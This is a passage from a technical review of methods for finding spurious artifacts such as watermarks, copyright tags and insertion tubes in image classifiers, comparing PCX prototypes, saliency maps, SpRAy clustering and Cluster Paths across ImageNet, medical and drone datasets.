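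One of the eight prototypes for "white wolf" had a high relevance for fence concepts, and its example images show wolves behind fences. The researchers found lynxes behind fences in the same way. In the class "ostrich", a fence appeared in a single outlier prediction instead. The model correctly recognised an ostrich behind a fence, but the fence contributed strongly to the score, while it had no relevance in the nearest prototype.

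Prototypes also revealed dogs in the class "tennis ball" and cats in "bucket". In the class "pickelhaube", a spiked German helmet, one prototype relied on uniforms and almost ignored the helmet's dome shape. Its example images show soldiers whose heads are outside the frame. Dreyer and colleagues attribute this to the random cropping and shifting of images during training (data augmentation), so the fault may lie in how the images were prepared rather than in the dataset.

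Some prototypes consisted of images with wrong labels. ImageNet's creators gathered pictures by keyword search, and ambiguous names brought in the wrong objects:

- tigers in "tiger cat"
- Leopard Lacewing butterflies in "lacewing", which is a different kind of insect
- cars and buses in "passenger car", which means a railway carriage
- Blue Lynx Ragdoll cats in "lynx"

These errors also affect how PCX describes correct images. For a photograph of an orange tiger cat asleep on a blanket, the most similar prototype was a tiger.

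Many other prototypes show harmless variation. Hens fall into groups by colour, and polar bears by whether they are on ice, in water or in front of a grey background. PCX cannot determine whether a group is acceptable. Ice behind a bear and a fence in front of a wolf both correlate with the label, so the auditor has to decide which of them the model may use.

These cases show that prototypes can draw a researcher's attention to artifacts, but not how reliably they do so. Dreyer and colleagues present them as examples, without saying how many classes they searched or how often a suspicious prototype turned out to be harmless. Members of the same group had already found white watermarks in other ImageNet classes, so they had some idea what to look for. They also did not remove the watermark, the cats or the fences from the images to measure how the predictions changed.

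### Five measures of a prototype

To evaluate PCX more systematically, Dreyer and colleagues scored prototypes for 20 ImageNet classes in VGG16, ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0. They used five measures:

- Faithfulness summarises the test in which the researchers switch off a prototype's top concepts one after another. It is the area under the curve of the change in the class score.
- Stability measures whether the prototypes stay the same when the data change slightly. The researchers compute five prototypes on each of several overlapping subsets of the images, pair them up across subsets and calculate the cosine similarity, which is highest when two vectors point in the same direction.
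- Sparseness measures how far a prototype concentrates on a few concepts. It is high when the prototype differs strongly from a vector in which all concepts count equally.
- Coverage is again the share of images that PCX assigns to the right one of eight related classes. Guessing would give 12.5%.
- Outlier detection is again the separation of these eight classes from five others. The score is an AUC, so guessing would give 50.

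For coverage and outlier detection, the researchers drew the classes at random seven times from each of seven animal families and averaged the 49 results. The next table compares prototypes made from LRP relevances with prototypes made from activations. For the activations, the researchers reduced each channel to its maximum or its mean. Each cell lists the results for VGG16, ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0, in that order, averaged over each network's layers.

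| Measure | LRP relevances (ε-rule) | Maximum activations | Mean activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 12.2 / 14.2 / 7.4 | 11.9 / 12.5 / 6.3 | 11.1 / 13.1 / 5.9 |
| Stability | 91.7 / 90.6 / 96.1 | 99.3 / 99.2 / 99.1 | 98.7 / 98.8 / 92.8 |
| Sparseness | 37.1 / 36.6 / 37.0 | 7.1 / 4.9 / 9.8 | 11.4 / 12.2 / 24.0 |
| Coverage | 56.4 / 66.5 / 71.3 | 27.5 / 39.5 / 36.1 | 24.8 / 41.6 / 36.1 |
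| Outlier detection | 70.9 / 78.8 / 82.8 | 54.3 / 57.7 / 57.3 | 55.8 / 60.8 / 60.2 |

Relevances roughly doubled coverage on VGG16 and EfficientNet. Outlier detection with maximum activations was only a little better than guessing. These differences are far larger than the standard errors, which are at most 0.5 points for both measures.

The advantage in faithfulness is smaller. On VGG16, relevances scored 12.2 and maximum activations 11.9, so a prototype made from activations ranked the concepts almost as well. Activations did worse in a similar test in *Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management*, which deleted or inserted channels in a car detector and in a network that outlines flooded areas, using 100 validation images. Ranking the channels by activation was only slightly better than a random order, while ranking by LRP relevance was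 much better.

Activations scored best on stability in most comparisons, but this may be a side effect of their low sparseness. If all channels count almost equally in every prototype, the prototypes look much the same whichever images go into them, so they would be stable but not very informative to the auditor.

Relevances may also have had an advantage in the coverage test that would not carry over to artifacts. A relevance vector explains the score of one class. If the researchers explained each image for its own class, which seems likely, two terriers of different breeds got different vectors even where they activated the same neurons, because the weights that lead to the two class scores differ. Two images of cartons, one with a watermark and one without, belong to the same class and so share the same output weights. Only their activations and the paths these take through the network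 can separate them, so telling them apart could be harder than the coverage scores suggest.

### Recognising images that do not belong

The likelihood that PCX computes can also flag images of a kind that the model has never seen, a task called out-of-distribution detection. Dreyer and colleagues mixed a classifier's normal test images with images from unrelated datasets and measured how well the likelihood of the predicted class separated the two. They used one prototype per class, in the last convolutional layer.

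The PCX paper compares its method with three established ones. MSP uses the highest class probability, on the assumption that a model is less certain about unfamiliar images. Energy combines all the class scores into a single number. The Mahalanobis method measures how far an image's activations are from those typical of the class, taking covariances into account.

For bird classifiers trained on CUB-200, PCX detected unrelated images (scenes, textures and ImageNet photographs without birds) with an average AUC of 98.0, compared with 92.0 for MSP, 87.4 for Energy and 80.8 for Mahalanobis. A simpler version of PCX using Euclidean distance to the prototype scored 97.1, so most of PCX's gain over the other methods here does not depend on the covariances.

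The average overstates PCX's usual lead over Energy because Energy did badly on EfficientNet, where its AUC on LSUN was 47.7, worse than guessing. On VGG16 and ResNet-18, Energy was the strongest of the established methods, averaging 95.4 and 96.0, compared with 98.3 and 98.7 for PCX.

On the other two datasets, Energy was slightly better than PCX. For classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, Energy averaged 89.5 and PCX 87.2. On the first 50 classes of ImageNet, Energy averaged 99.6 and PCX 99.1. PCX's remaining advantage is that it can show why it missed an image, as it did with the blurry picture and the Windsor tie.

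This kind of alarm has limited value for finding artifacts. The blurry picture passed because blur was already typical of the class. Images with a common artifact would also pass, because they helped define what counts as typical.

None of these tests measures how often an auditor finds a planted artifact. An auditor could still miss a watermark in a prototype that scores well on all five.

### Planted artifacts in medical data

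Pahde and colleagues came closer to such a test when they applied PCX to medical classifiers in 2025. They planted an artifact in one class of each of four datasets and trained models on the result:

- In ISIC 2019, they put a black circle, like the edge of a microscope's field of view, around 20% of the melanomas.
- In HyperKvasir, a set of endoscopy images, they added a timestamp to 10% of the images that show disease.
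- In CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, they brightened 10% of the images that show an enlarged heart.
- In PTB-XL, a set of electrocardiograms, they inserted noise into the first second of one of the twelve leads, in 50% of the recordings that show a thickened left ventricle.

They also tested whether the models relied on the artifacts by adding the artifacts to every test case. The table gives the false positive rate, the share of cases outside the affected class that the model assigns to that class. This rate rose steeply in every model, showing that they all relied on the artifacts.

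| Data | Model | Planted artifact | False positive rate, clean | False positive rate, artifact added | Did a prototype show the artifact? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC 2019 | ResNet50 | Black circle | 0.02 | 0.85 | Yes |
| HyperKvasir | ResNet50 | Timestamp | 0.02 | 0.48 | Yes |
| HyperKvasir | Vision Transformer | Timestamp | 0.01 | 0.70 | No |
| CheXpert | VGG16 | Brightness | 0.07 | 0.58 | Yes |
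| CheXpert | Vision Transformer | Brightness | 0.12 | 0.97 | Yes |
| PTB-XL | XResNet1d50 | Noise | 0.00 | 0.43 | Yes |

In five of the six cases, one prototype focused on the planted artifact. The electrocardiogram case is the best evidence that ordinary predictions are worth studying. When Pahde and colleagues grouped the recordings by relevance, those with the noise formed a coherent group but did not look like outliers, probably because there were so many of them. PCX gave them a prototype with high relevance for two neurons that respond to the noise. This prototype covered 50% of the test recordings, the same share to which the researchers had added noise.

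The artifact in the brightened X-rays has no outline that a heatmap could show. In VGG16, the researchers could not find it by looking for unusual neurons, and the neurons involved were hard to interpret. But one prototype appeared to consist of brightened images, and an auditor who sees six such images side by side is more likely to notice what they share.

The audit missed the planted artifact, a timestamp, in the Vision Transformer for endoscopy images. A Vision Transformer cuts an image into patches and relates them to each other, instead of sliding small sets of weights across it. The model's prototypes differed in clinically valid features, and none focused mainly on the timestamp. Yet it relied on the timestamp more than the other endoscopy models did. When every image had a timestamp, its accuracy fell from 0.93 to 0.42, compared with 0.97 to 0.60 for ResNet50 and 0.97 to 0.68 for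 VGG16. A model can therefore rely on an artifact even when none of its prototypes focuses mainly on it.

Pahde and colleagues describe a general difficulty with this kind of network. The last-layer neurons they examined can have negative as well as positive activations, so the size of an activation does not indicate how strongly a concept is present. This makes the concepts harder to interpret, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because PCX did find the brightness artifact in the other Vision Transformer.

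Results were also mixed for artifacts that were already in the data. In the endoscopy images, one prototype for healthy tissue consisted of pictures that all contained the insertion tube, the flexible shaft of the endoscope. In the X-rays, the researchers looked for pacemakers, which are more common in patients with enlarged hearts, but no prototype clearly represented them. One neuron that seems to respond to pacemakers and similar objects was highly relevant in all the prototypes, so an auditor who only compares prototypes with each other could miss it.

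The researchers knew throughout which artifacts to look for. Someone who planted a timestamp will recognise it in a prototype more easily than someone who isn't expecting one, and the study did not measure how often an uninformed auditor would succeed.

### Endoscopy with doctors as readers

The insertion tube also turned up in *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection* (Storås, Dreyer and colleagues, 2025), a study led by researchers at SimulaMet in Oslo and co-authored by several developers of PCX. The team trained a ResNet152 to classify HyperKvasir images as normal or abnormal, and it reached 95.3% accuracy on the test set. Early experiments had suggested that the model reacted to black corners and bright reflections, so the team cropped the images and evened out the contrast before the final training.

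The prototypes for the "normal" class showed that the model used the insertion tube and a green inset picture, neither of which is a sign of health. Some endoscopes add the inset to show the position of the instrument. In the prototypes for the "abnormal" class, polyps that doctors had dyed blue formed a separate group, which suggests that the model might treat the same polyp differently before and after dyeing.

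Storås and colleagues tested whether the model relied on the insertion tube because concept heatmaps had shown instruments counting in favour of "normal". They cut tubes out of some images and pasted them into others. Accuracy on abnormal images fell from 0.943 to 0.783, while accuracy on normal images rose from 0.949 to 0.967. If the pasted tubes had only made the model less accurate overall, accuracy on normal images would probably have fallen too. The result supports the view that the model uses a tube as evidence for "normal", although a tube pasted over a polyp would also push predictions towards "normal" by hiding the polyp. The researchers did not run a similar test for the green inset.

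The researchers found more suspected artifacts in the instrument images by examining concept heatmaps for individual images, not the prototypes. The model associated instruments marked with the number 20 with the "abnormal" class. A concept for black edges and text was also highly relevant for that class, even though the researchers had cropped the images to remove black edges.

The team also sent its explanations to five experienced gastroenterologists with some knowledge of machine learning. Three viewed the PCX displays positively overall, one thought them useful only for developing models, and one was negative. The doctors did not find the prototype maps intuitive, and some complained that the example images were too small. But they recognised most of the prototypes as particular findings, conditions or parts of the body, and largely agreed on what each one showed.

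This suggests that experts can interpret prototypes without labels. But the questionnaire asked them to match prototypes to medical findings and diagnoses, not to look for artifacts. Doctors may find artifacts harder to notice because tubes and inset pictures are a normal part of their work.

### Cars and floods seen from drones

In March 2026, researchers from Fraunhofer HHI and the Aristotle University of Thessaloniki applied PCX to drone images of floods. This was PCX's first use beyond classification. They describe the work, which included the deletion test mentioned above, as a pilot study.

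Three of the car detector's four prototypes stood for white cars, dark cars and red ambulances. The fourth stood for blurry cars and covered 11% of the training examples. Its relevance vector was almost the opposite of the average for all cars, with a cosine similarity of −0.98, because the model made less use of the concepts that usually support a detection. The researchers suggest warning the user whenever a new detection matches this prototype, since the prediction is then less reliable. Blur seems to mark images that lack the usual evidence for a car, whereas it had become evidence for the class in the "Windsor tie" case.

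The flood network had ten prototypes. Some showed long, narrow stretches of water, one showed flooded plains, and another showed small floods at street level. Two resembled the average flood less than the others did, and the researchers thought they were probably outliers. The researchers did not report an artifact in either network.

PCX also flagged a mistake by the car detector, which had taken a window in a roof for a white car. The detection overused a concept for the side windows of white vehicles compared with the nearest prototype, and PCX marked it as an outlier. This is a single example, and the study does not report how many of the detector's errors PCX flags or how many correct detections it flags by mistake. Those rates matter for this detector, which had an F1 score of only 0.571 for cars. (F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of cars that the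 detector finds.)

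## Saliency maps and the clustering of saliency maps

A saliency map is a heatmap of each pixel's relevance to one prediction. It takes much less preparation than a prototype because the auditor needs only the trained model and one image. She does not need concept labels or the training set, or have to interpret any neurons. If the model used something in the corner of a photograph, the map can show this directly.

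### The horse and the copyright tag

The best-known artifact found with saliency maps is in PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs with 20 object classes. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen et al., 2019) used it to compare a deep network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that works with statistics of small image patches. Both were accurate on the test set, including on horses.

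The LRP heatmaps of the deep network and the Fisher vector classifier looked very different. For a photograph of a horse and rider, the deep network's relevance lay on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's lay mostly in the lower left corner, on a small copyright tag naming the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse photographs carry such a tag, which people had overlooked because nobody looks through thousands of training images one by one.

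The researchers then tested whether the two classifiers, which had been trained on the same tagged photographs, relied on the tag. Only the Fisher vector classifier did. Cutting the tag out of horse photographs considerably weakened its evidence for "horse" but hardly changed the deep network's output. When the researchers pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier's prediction changed from "car" to "horse".

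Lapuschkin and colleagues call this kind of reliance a Clever Hans effect, after a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading the examiner's body language.

### What a saliency map leaves open

A saliency map shows where the relevance lies, but the auditor has to work out what the model found there. This is easy with a tag in an otherwise empty corner, but harder when every image contains the artifact. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) added a watermark to every photograph in a set of celebrity faces and trained a network to recognise smiles. The watermark was usually bold on smiling faces and faint on the others. The heatmaps clearly highlight the watermark, but its position does not explain the prediction. An auditor would have to compare several maps and notice that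 a bold watermark counted for "smiling" and against "not smiling".

Saliency maps also cannot separate features that share the same pixels. Delzer and Bender used microscope images of breast cancer from two hospitals, one with pinker images and the other with more purple ones. The colour covers the same pixels as the cells, so if a map highlights a group of cells, the model may have used their shape, their colour or both.

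The biggest practical problem is that somebody has to look at each map. A map without a suspicious region only shows that this one prediction looks fine, because the image may not contain the artifact. If a fifth of the images in a class contain an artifact, as with the horse tags, an auditor who looks at 14 randomly chosen maps has a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, though she must also recognise it. If only 1% of the images contain it, she needs 299 maps for the same chance, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes.

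Averaging the maps of a class saves work but hides the differences between them. Lapuschkin and colleagues give the class "ship" as an example. Their network used the wheelhouse, the sails or the bow, depending on the picture, but the average map highlights the centre of the image. An artifact that appears in a few images would fade in the same way.

### Spectral Relevance Analysis

Lapuschkin and colleagues proposed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) to reduce this work. It groups the saliency maps of a class by similarity, so the auditor can look at a few examples from each group. Like PCX, it needs no artifact labels and does not change the model.

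The auditor first computes a map for every image of the class and shrinks the maps to a lower resolution. This speeds up the calculation and makes it more robust. She then builds a graph in which each map is a node and has links only to its nearest neighbours, the few maps most similar to it. Delzer and Bender give a common formula for the strength of a link between two maps $\mathbf{h}_i$ and $\mathbf{h}_j$:

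$$s_{ij}=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert\mathbf{h}_i-\mathbf{h}_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

Identical maps have a similarity $s_{ij}$ of 1, and the similarity falls towards 0 as the maps become more different. The setting $\sigma$ determines how quickly it falls. For maps that are not neighbours, $s_{ij}$ is 0.

The similarities form a matrix $\mathbf{S}$. With $\mathbf{D}$ as the diagonal matrix that holds the sum of each map's similarities, the normalised graph Laplacian is

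$$\mathbf{L}=\mathbf{I}-\mathbf{D}^{-1}\mathbf{S}.$$

The eigenvalues of $\mathbf{L}$, together called its spectrum, indicate how many groups the graph contains. Each eigenvector assigns one number to each image, and its eigenvalue is small if strongly linked images have similar numbers. If the graph consists of several separate pieces, $\mathbf{L}$ has one zero eigenvalue for each piece, because all the images in a piece can share a number. If weak links connect the pieces, these eigenvalues stay close to zero. The auditor sorts the eigenvalues in ascending order and counts those before the first large jump, called the eigenvalue gap.

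In a small invented example, images 1, 2 and 3 show horses with a relevant tag, and images 4 and 5 show horses without one. Links within each group have a strength of about 1, and a single link of strength 0.1 connects images 3 and 4. The eigenvalues are 0, 0.06, 1.48, 1.50 and 1.96, and the jump after the second value indicates two groups. The eigenvector for 0.06 has the entries 1.0, 1.0, 0.9, −2.7 and −2.9 for images 1 to 5 (its overall scale is arbitrary), which separate the two groups.

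With real data, the auditor keeps the eigenvectors for the smallest eigenvalues. Their entries give each image a short list of coordinates, called its spectral embedding. A standard algorithm such as k-means can find clusters in these coordinates. The auditor can also plot the images in two dimensions with t-SNE or UMAP, which are designed to keep similar items close together, and inspect examples from each cluster.

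Lapuschkin and colleagues did not explain why they used spectral clustering instead of applying k-means to the maps directly. Delzer and Bender suggest one reason may be that spectral clustering can find irregularly shaped clusters, such as a long curved band, which k-means tends to split.

SpRAy found four clusters for the Fisher vector classifier's horse images. In one, the relevance lay on the horse and rider, and in another, on wooden hurdles and other surroundings typical of riding. The remaining two showed the copyright tag, one in upright photographs and the other in wide ones.

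SpRAy also revealed an artifact in the aeroplane class that the researchers had missed when they examined heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand. Large eigenvalue gaps first suggested that the class contained very different groups. The deep network accepts only square images, so the researchers had padded the borders of other photographs. For aeroplanes this padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as evidence for "aeroplane". Changing the padding method strongly changed the network's output. Because the artifact came from preparing the images, searching the original photographs could not have revealed it.

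### A search through ImageNet

An auditor can compare the eigenvalues of 20 classes by eye, but hardly those of 1,000. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, therefore added a score that ranks the classes by how clearly their clusters separate. It uses Fisher discriminant analysis, which compares the scatter between clusters with the scatter within them. For $K$ clusters with means $\boldsymbol{\mu}_k$ and an overall mean $\boldsymbol{\mu}$, these are

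$$\mathbf{S}^{(b)}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\boldsymbol{\mu}_k-\boldsymbol{\mu})(\boldsymbol{\mu}_k-\boldsymbol{\mu})^\top,\qquad \mathbf{S}^{(w)}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{i\in C_k}(\mathbf{x}_i-\boldsymbol{\mu}_k)(\mathbf{x}_i-\boldsymbol{\mu}_k)^\top,$$

where $\mathbf{x}_i$ is the spectral embedding of image $i$ and $C_k$ is the set of images in cluster $k$. The method looks for directions in which the clusters lie far apart but are narrow, and it turns the result into a separability $R$. The right number of clusters is unknown, so the score $\tau$ averages $R$ over a set $\mathbb{K}$ of different clusterings:

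$$\tau=\frac{1}{|\mathbb{K}|}\sum_{C\in\mathbb{K}}R(C).$$

A high $\tau$ means that the model's saliency maps for this class fall into clearly different groups, one of which may depend on an artifact.

Anders and colleagues first tried the score on handwritten digits with planted artifacts. They trained ten networks, and for each one they gave a distinctive colour to 20% of the training images of one digit. They then coloured all the test images to see how much each network relied on the colour. The score was high for six digits, and for five of these, accuracy fell from 98–99% on clean images to below 30% on coloured ones. For the sixth, the digit 1, the clusters separated well although the colour confused the network relatively little. For the digit 8, the score was close to zero although the network often mistook coloured digits for an 8, so an auditor who relied on the ranking would have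 missed the artifact.

The researchers then ranked the ImageNet classes for a VGG16 network. To check the ranking, they looked for suspected artifacts by hand in the 20 highest-scoring classes, the 20 lowest-scoring classes and 63 random ones. Within the top 20, a higher score was a good sign that the class contained a suspected artifact. In the other two sets, the score was little better than chance, and even some of the lowest-scoring classes contained suspected artifacts. An auditor can therefore use high scores to decide where to look first, but cannot rule out artifacts in a class because its score is low. The hand labels were subjective and recorded only whether a class seemed to contain an artifact.

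In the class "garbage truck", a cluster far from the other images contained pictures with the same watermark. In "stole", the relevance in one cluster was concentrated on mannequin heads. The class "carton" had two watermarks: Chinese characters, which PCX later found as well, and a small one in Latin letters, which also appears in other classes. A cluster in "mountain bike" contained pictures with a grey border and a watermark. "Laptop" received a very high score because it has many near-copies of one picture, showing the same laptop from the same angle with different patterns on its lid.

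Some of these artifacts had little effect on predictions. Anders and colleagues pasted several of them into every validation image from 100 classes and measured the accuracy of a fine-tuned version of the network. A pattern of puzzle pieces from the class "jigsaw puzzle" made accuracy collapse. To the researchers' surprise, the garbage truck watermark barely lowered accuracy, although it had high relevance in the heatmaps and a cluster of its own. The watermark may still raise the score for "garbage truck", because accuracy changes only when an artifact pushes one class's score past another's. But the result suggests that neither a clear cluster nor high relevance in a heatmap is enough to show that the network relies strongly on an artifact.

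### From pixel positions to latent relevances

SpRAy and PCX both group the predictions of a class by their explanations. The main difference is that SpRAy in its original form compares the relevance at each position in the image, while PCX compares the relevance of each concept, summed over all positions.

Clustering saliency maps can separate images that share an artifact if the artifact's position varies. Suppose we divide each saliency map into quarters and record the share of relevance in each, in the order top left, top right, bottom left, bottom right. One photograph has a tag at the bottom left, with shares of (0.1, 0.1, 0.7, 0.1). A second has the same tag at the bottom right, with (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.7). A third has no tag, and the model used an animal at the top left, with (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1). The squared distance between any two of these maps is 0.72, so the two photographs with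 a tag are no more similar to each other than to the one without. If a channel for the tag received 70% of the relevance in both tagged photographs, and the other channels matched, the two photographs would have identical concept relevance vectors.

The two clusters of horse tags are probably a mild case of this problem. The tag is in a corner in both, but its position on the map differs between upright and wide photographs. If an artifact can appear anywhere, SpRAy might produce many small clusters or none.

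Positions can also help identify an artifact. In the aeroplane images, the sky and the padding could both be plain blue. If the same channels respond to both, summing over positions combines valid evidence (the sky) with the artifact (the padding), while a pixel map shows that the relevance lies in a strip along the border.

Anders and colleagues also ran SpRAy on relevances from layers inside the network, which the 2019 paper had not explored. They compared the separability score across layers for three classes. The artifacts in "laptop" and "mountain bike" were simple patterns with a fixed appearance, and these classes separated best at the input. "Swimming trunks" separated best at an intermediate layer, where one cluster showed men's bare upper bodies, which often appear with swimming trunks but do not identify them. The researchers conclude, from only a few examples, that more complex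 artifacts tend to separate better in deeper layers.

The "swimming trunks" case also shows how much the auditor still has to judge for herself. Of the 32 clusters, the one with the upper bodies contributed only the third most to the separability score. The two that contributed more contained similar, valid pictures of swimming trunks.

If the auditor runs SpRAy on latent relevances summed within each channel, she starts from the same kind of vector as in PCX. The two methods still differ in how they form groups and what they can do with a new image.

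| Step | SpRAy on saliency maps | SpRAy on latent relevances | PCX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of a prediction | Relevance at each pixel position | Relevances in one layer, with or without positions | Relevance of each concept, summed over positions |
| Grouping | Neighbour graph, then clustering | Neighbour graph, then clustering | Gaussian mixture model |
| Number of groups | Read from the eigenvalue gap, or several tried | Read from the eigenvalue gap, or several tried | Chosen by the user |
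| New prediction | Needs a new graph or an extra rule | Needs a new graph or an extra rule | Gets a log-likelihood and a closest prototype |
| What the auditor inspects | Images and heatmaps from each cluster | Images from each cluster | Images near each prototype and its most relevant concepts |

The spectral embedding contains coordinates only for the images in the graph. To place a new image, the user has to add it and repeat the calculation, or use a separate rule to match it to a cluster. SpRAy also does not estimate a density, so it has no direct counterpart to the log-likelihood that PCX uses to flag unusual predictions. PCX is therefore more convenient for monitoring a model in use. These differences matter less for a one-off search of the training data, and SpRAy has the advantage that its clusters do not need to be bell-shaped. It also needs no covariance matrices, which are hard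 to estimate for small classes.

### How well SpRAy recovers known groups

The early SpRAy studies mainly report artifacts that the researchers found. In April 2026, Delzer and Bender published a test in which they knew the correct groups. They needed these groups because several methods for correcting a model require labels marking which training images contain the artifact. As far as Delzer and Bender knew, SpRAy was the only broadly suitable way to get such labels without annotating the images by hand.

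They trained ResNet-18 networks on five datasets, each with two classes and one artifact:

- Squares consists of synthetic images with a small square on a plain background. The task is to tell whether the square is dark or bright, and the artifact is the brightness of the background.
- CelebA Smiling contains the celebrity faces with bold and faint watermarks.
- CelebA Blond asks whether a person is blond, and the artifact is the person's gender.
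- Camelyon17 contains the microscope images from two hospitals. The task is to detect cancer, and the artifact is the colour cast.
- Follicles contains microscope images of ovarian follicles at two stages of growth. The stage depends on the layers of cells around the follicle, and the artifact is the follicle's size.

For every dataset except Follicles, the researchers used 1,000 images for training and validation and made two versions of each dataset. In the symmetric version, the artifact agrees with the label in 98% of the images, with only 10 exceptions in each class. In the asymmetric version, half of the images in class A have the artifact, but only 10 of the 500 in class B do. The researchers left the natural imbalance in Follicles unchanged.

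Delzer and Bender used CRP to compute relevances inside the network, then ran SpRAy on them. The table shows the share of images in each SpRAy group that belonged there. The four numbers are for class A without and with the artifact, then class B without and with it. For artifacts that vary by degree, such as brightness, the researchers chose which half of the range counts as "with". The table also gives the model's test accuracy in its worst group, which is low when the model relies heavily on the artifact.

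| Dataset | Version | Model's accuracy in its worst group (%) | Correct images in each SpRAy group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | Symmetric | 1.8 | 100.0 / 100.0 / 81.8 / 99.8 |
| Squares | Asymmetric | 12.0 | 99.2 / 98.4 / 99.8 / 100.0 |
| CelebA Smiling | Symmetric | 7.3 | 99.1 / 20.0 / 58.3 / 99.4 |
| CelebA Smiling | Asymmetric | 1.0 | No usable groups |
| CelebA Blond | Symmetric | 38.2 | No usable groups |
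| CelebA Blond | Asymmetric | 40.6 | No usable groups |
| Camelyon17 | Symmetric | 9.2 | No usable groups in class A / 72.7 / 99.6 |
| Camelyon17 | Asymmetric | 42.1 | 71.3 / 64.5 / 99.8 / 81.8 |
| Follicles | Natural | 48.1 | 87.3 / 76.1 / 63.4 / 96.5 |

SpRAy worked well only on Squares, where the artifact is simple and easy to see. In the symmetric version of CelebA Smiling, it put 30 unsmiling faces into the group with a bold watermark. These included 6 of the 10 true exceptions, but the other 24 didn't belong there, so an auditor might not notice what the 6 had in common.

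Weak reliance cannot explain all the failures. In the asymmetric version of CelebA Smiling, the model classified only 1% of its worst group correctly, but the researchers found no usable clusters. This surprised them, since SpRAy had become known for finding a tag in the corner of horse photographs. They point out that the tag was either present or absent, whereas their watermark appeared in every image and varied continuously in opacity. The heatmaps would have highlighted the same corner in every case.

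Delzer and Bender also blame the tiny groups. Ten images of faces or tissue may differ so much that their relevances share no clear pattern. Group size can't be the only cause, though. In the asymmetric version of Camelyon17, SpRAy identified the group of 10 fairly well and had more trouble with the class split into equal halves, where only about two thirds of its labels were correct. The often subtle colour difference between the hospitals may have mattered more here than the group sizes.

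Sometimes the clusters reflected a different feature from the one the researchers were looking for. In Camelyon17, a few images from one hospital contain a black bar. By chance, all of these images were in class A, and SpRAy grouped them together instead of separating the hospitals. In CelebA Blond, the clusters often followed background colour instead of gender. Delzer and Bender count these cases as failures because they needed labels for the planned artifact. An auditor with no particular artifact in mind might find them useful, although the researchers did not test whether the models relied on the bar or the background.

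The results may therefore understate how useful SpRAy is for discovery, which does not require every image to be in the right group. But they are probably too favourable in another respect, because the researchers knew what the artifacts were and tried many settings until the clusters matched them. The researchers doubt that someone without this knowledge could have reached the same results.

The choice of layer mattered most. On Squares, an intermediate layer separated bright from dark backgrounds better than the penultimate one, while the other datasets usually worked best with one of the last two layers before the output. This agrees with what Anders and colleagues observed about simple and complex artifacts. The visual quality of the heatmaps did not reliably predict the quality of the clusters. Clear heatmaps often led to poor clusters on CelebA, and unclear ones often led to good clusters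 on Squares. Cluster quality seems to depend on whether the relevances are consistent within a group and differ between groups.

Automatic clustering almost never produced usable labels. Delzer and Bender tried k-means and three other algorithms, but only DBSCAN occasionally gave acceptable results. They got the labels in the table by drawing boundaries by hand on t-SNE and UMAP maps. They did not test PCX, but it may have the same problem because it forms its groups automatically, starting from k-means. For example, its mixture model might not give 10 unusual images among 500 their own prototype.

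### Grouping by activations across layers

SpRAy and PCX each describe a prediction at a single depth of the network, while *Cluster Paths* (Kroeger and Bindschaedler, 2025) follows it through several layers. The method applies k-means to the activations in each selected layer and records which cluster an image falls into. The sequence of cluster numbers, such as 2→5→1, is the image's path. An auditor can look at images that share a path, or compare two paths that differ in only one layer.

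The researchers tested the method with a planted artifact. They trained a small network to distinguish cats from dogs, using images in which 90% of the cats had a red patch and 90% of the dogs had a blue one. The network was right on 96.5% of test images with the same pattern, but on only 54% when the patch colours were random, so it relied almost entirely on the patch.

Nearly all of the 10,000 grouped images followed one of three paths. The first contained 4,578 images, of which 4,526 were dogs and 4,576 had a blue patch. The second contained 4,572 images, mostly cats with a red patch. The third contained 847 images with mixed patch colours and about as many cats as dogs. Patch colour and animal usually match, so the few exceptions are the most informative. The first path included 52 cats, and at least 50 of them must have had a blue patch, because only two images in that path lacked one.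 The network therefore grouped these cats with the dogs based on the patch rather than the animal.

Saliency maps also revealed this artifact. Four gradient-based methods placed almost all the relevance inside the patch when it was red or blue, but scattered the relevance when the patch was green or cyan, colours not linked to either class. The planted artifact is an easy case because it is so dominant, and the test does not show which method would do better on a subtle one.

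Cluster Paths uses activations, so its groups may reflect features the network detects but does not use. Kroeger and Bindschaedler acknowledge that the paths show correlations, not causes. To check how closely paths follow the network's decisions, they trained a second model to predict the network's output from the path alone. For a network that classifies hair colour in CelebA photographs, this model agreed with the network on 81% of images when the last layer had five clusters, and on about 90% when it had fifteen. Some of this agreement is expected because the last layer is so close to the output, but the earlier layers alone still gave 78%.

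Activations can also fail to reveal an artifact that is common within one class. Anders and colleagues put a small grey patch on 25% of the aeroplane images in CIFAR-10 and looked for outliers along the direction in which the activations varied most, but this worked barely better than chance. The same test worked perfectly when they put the patch on images of other classes and relabelled these as aeroplanes. The relabelled images stood out because the patch was their only sign of the class, while the real aeroplanes with a patch still looked like aeroplanes. Although the test looked for outliers rather than clusters, it shows why the activations of images with an artifact may not differ much from those of the rest of the class.

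Paths are also sensitive to position. When Kroeger and Bindschaedler shifted the CelebA photographs by up to 5% of their width and height, about a fifth of the cluster assignments changed, although the network's accuracy stayed at 91%. An artifact whose position varies between images may therefore be spread over several paths.

The number of possible paths also grows quickly with the number of layers. For a Vision Transformer trained on ImageNet, the researchers used only four layers, which still allowed 800,000 paths. Of these, 28,712 occurred. The 1,000 most common covered 47% of the images, so an auditor who inspected all 1,000 would miss any artifact that appears only on rarer paths.

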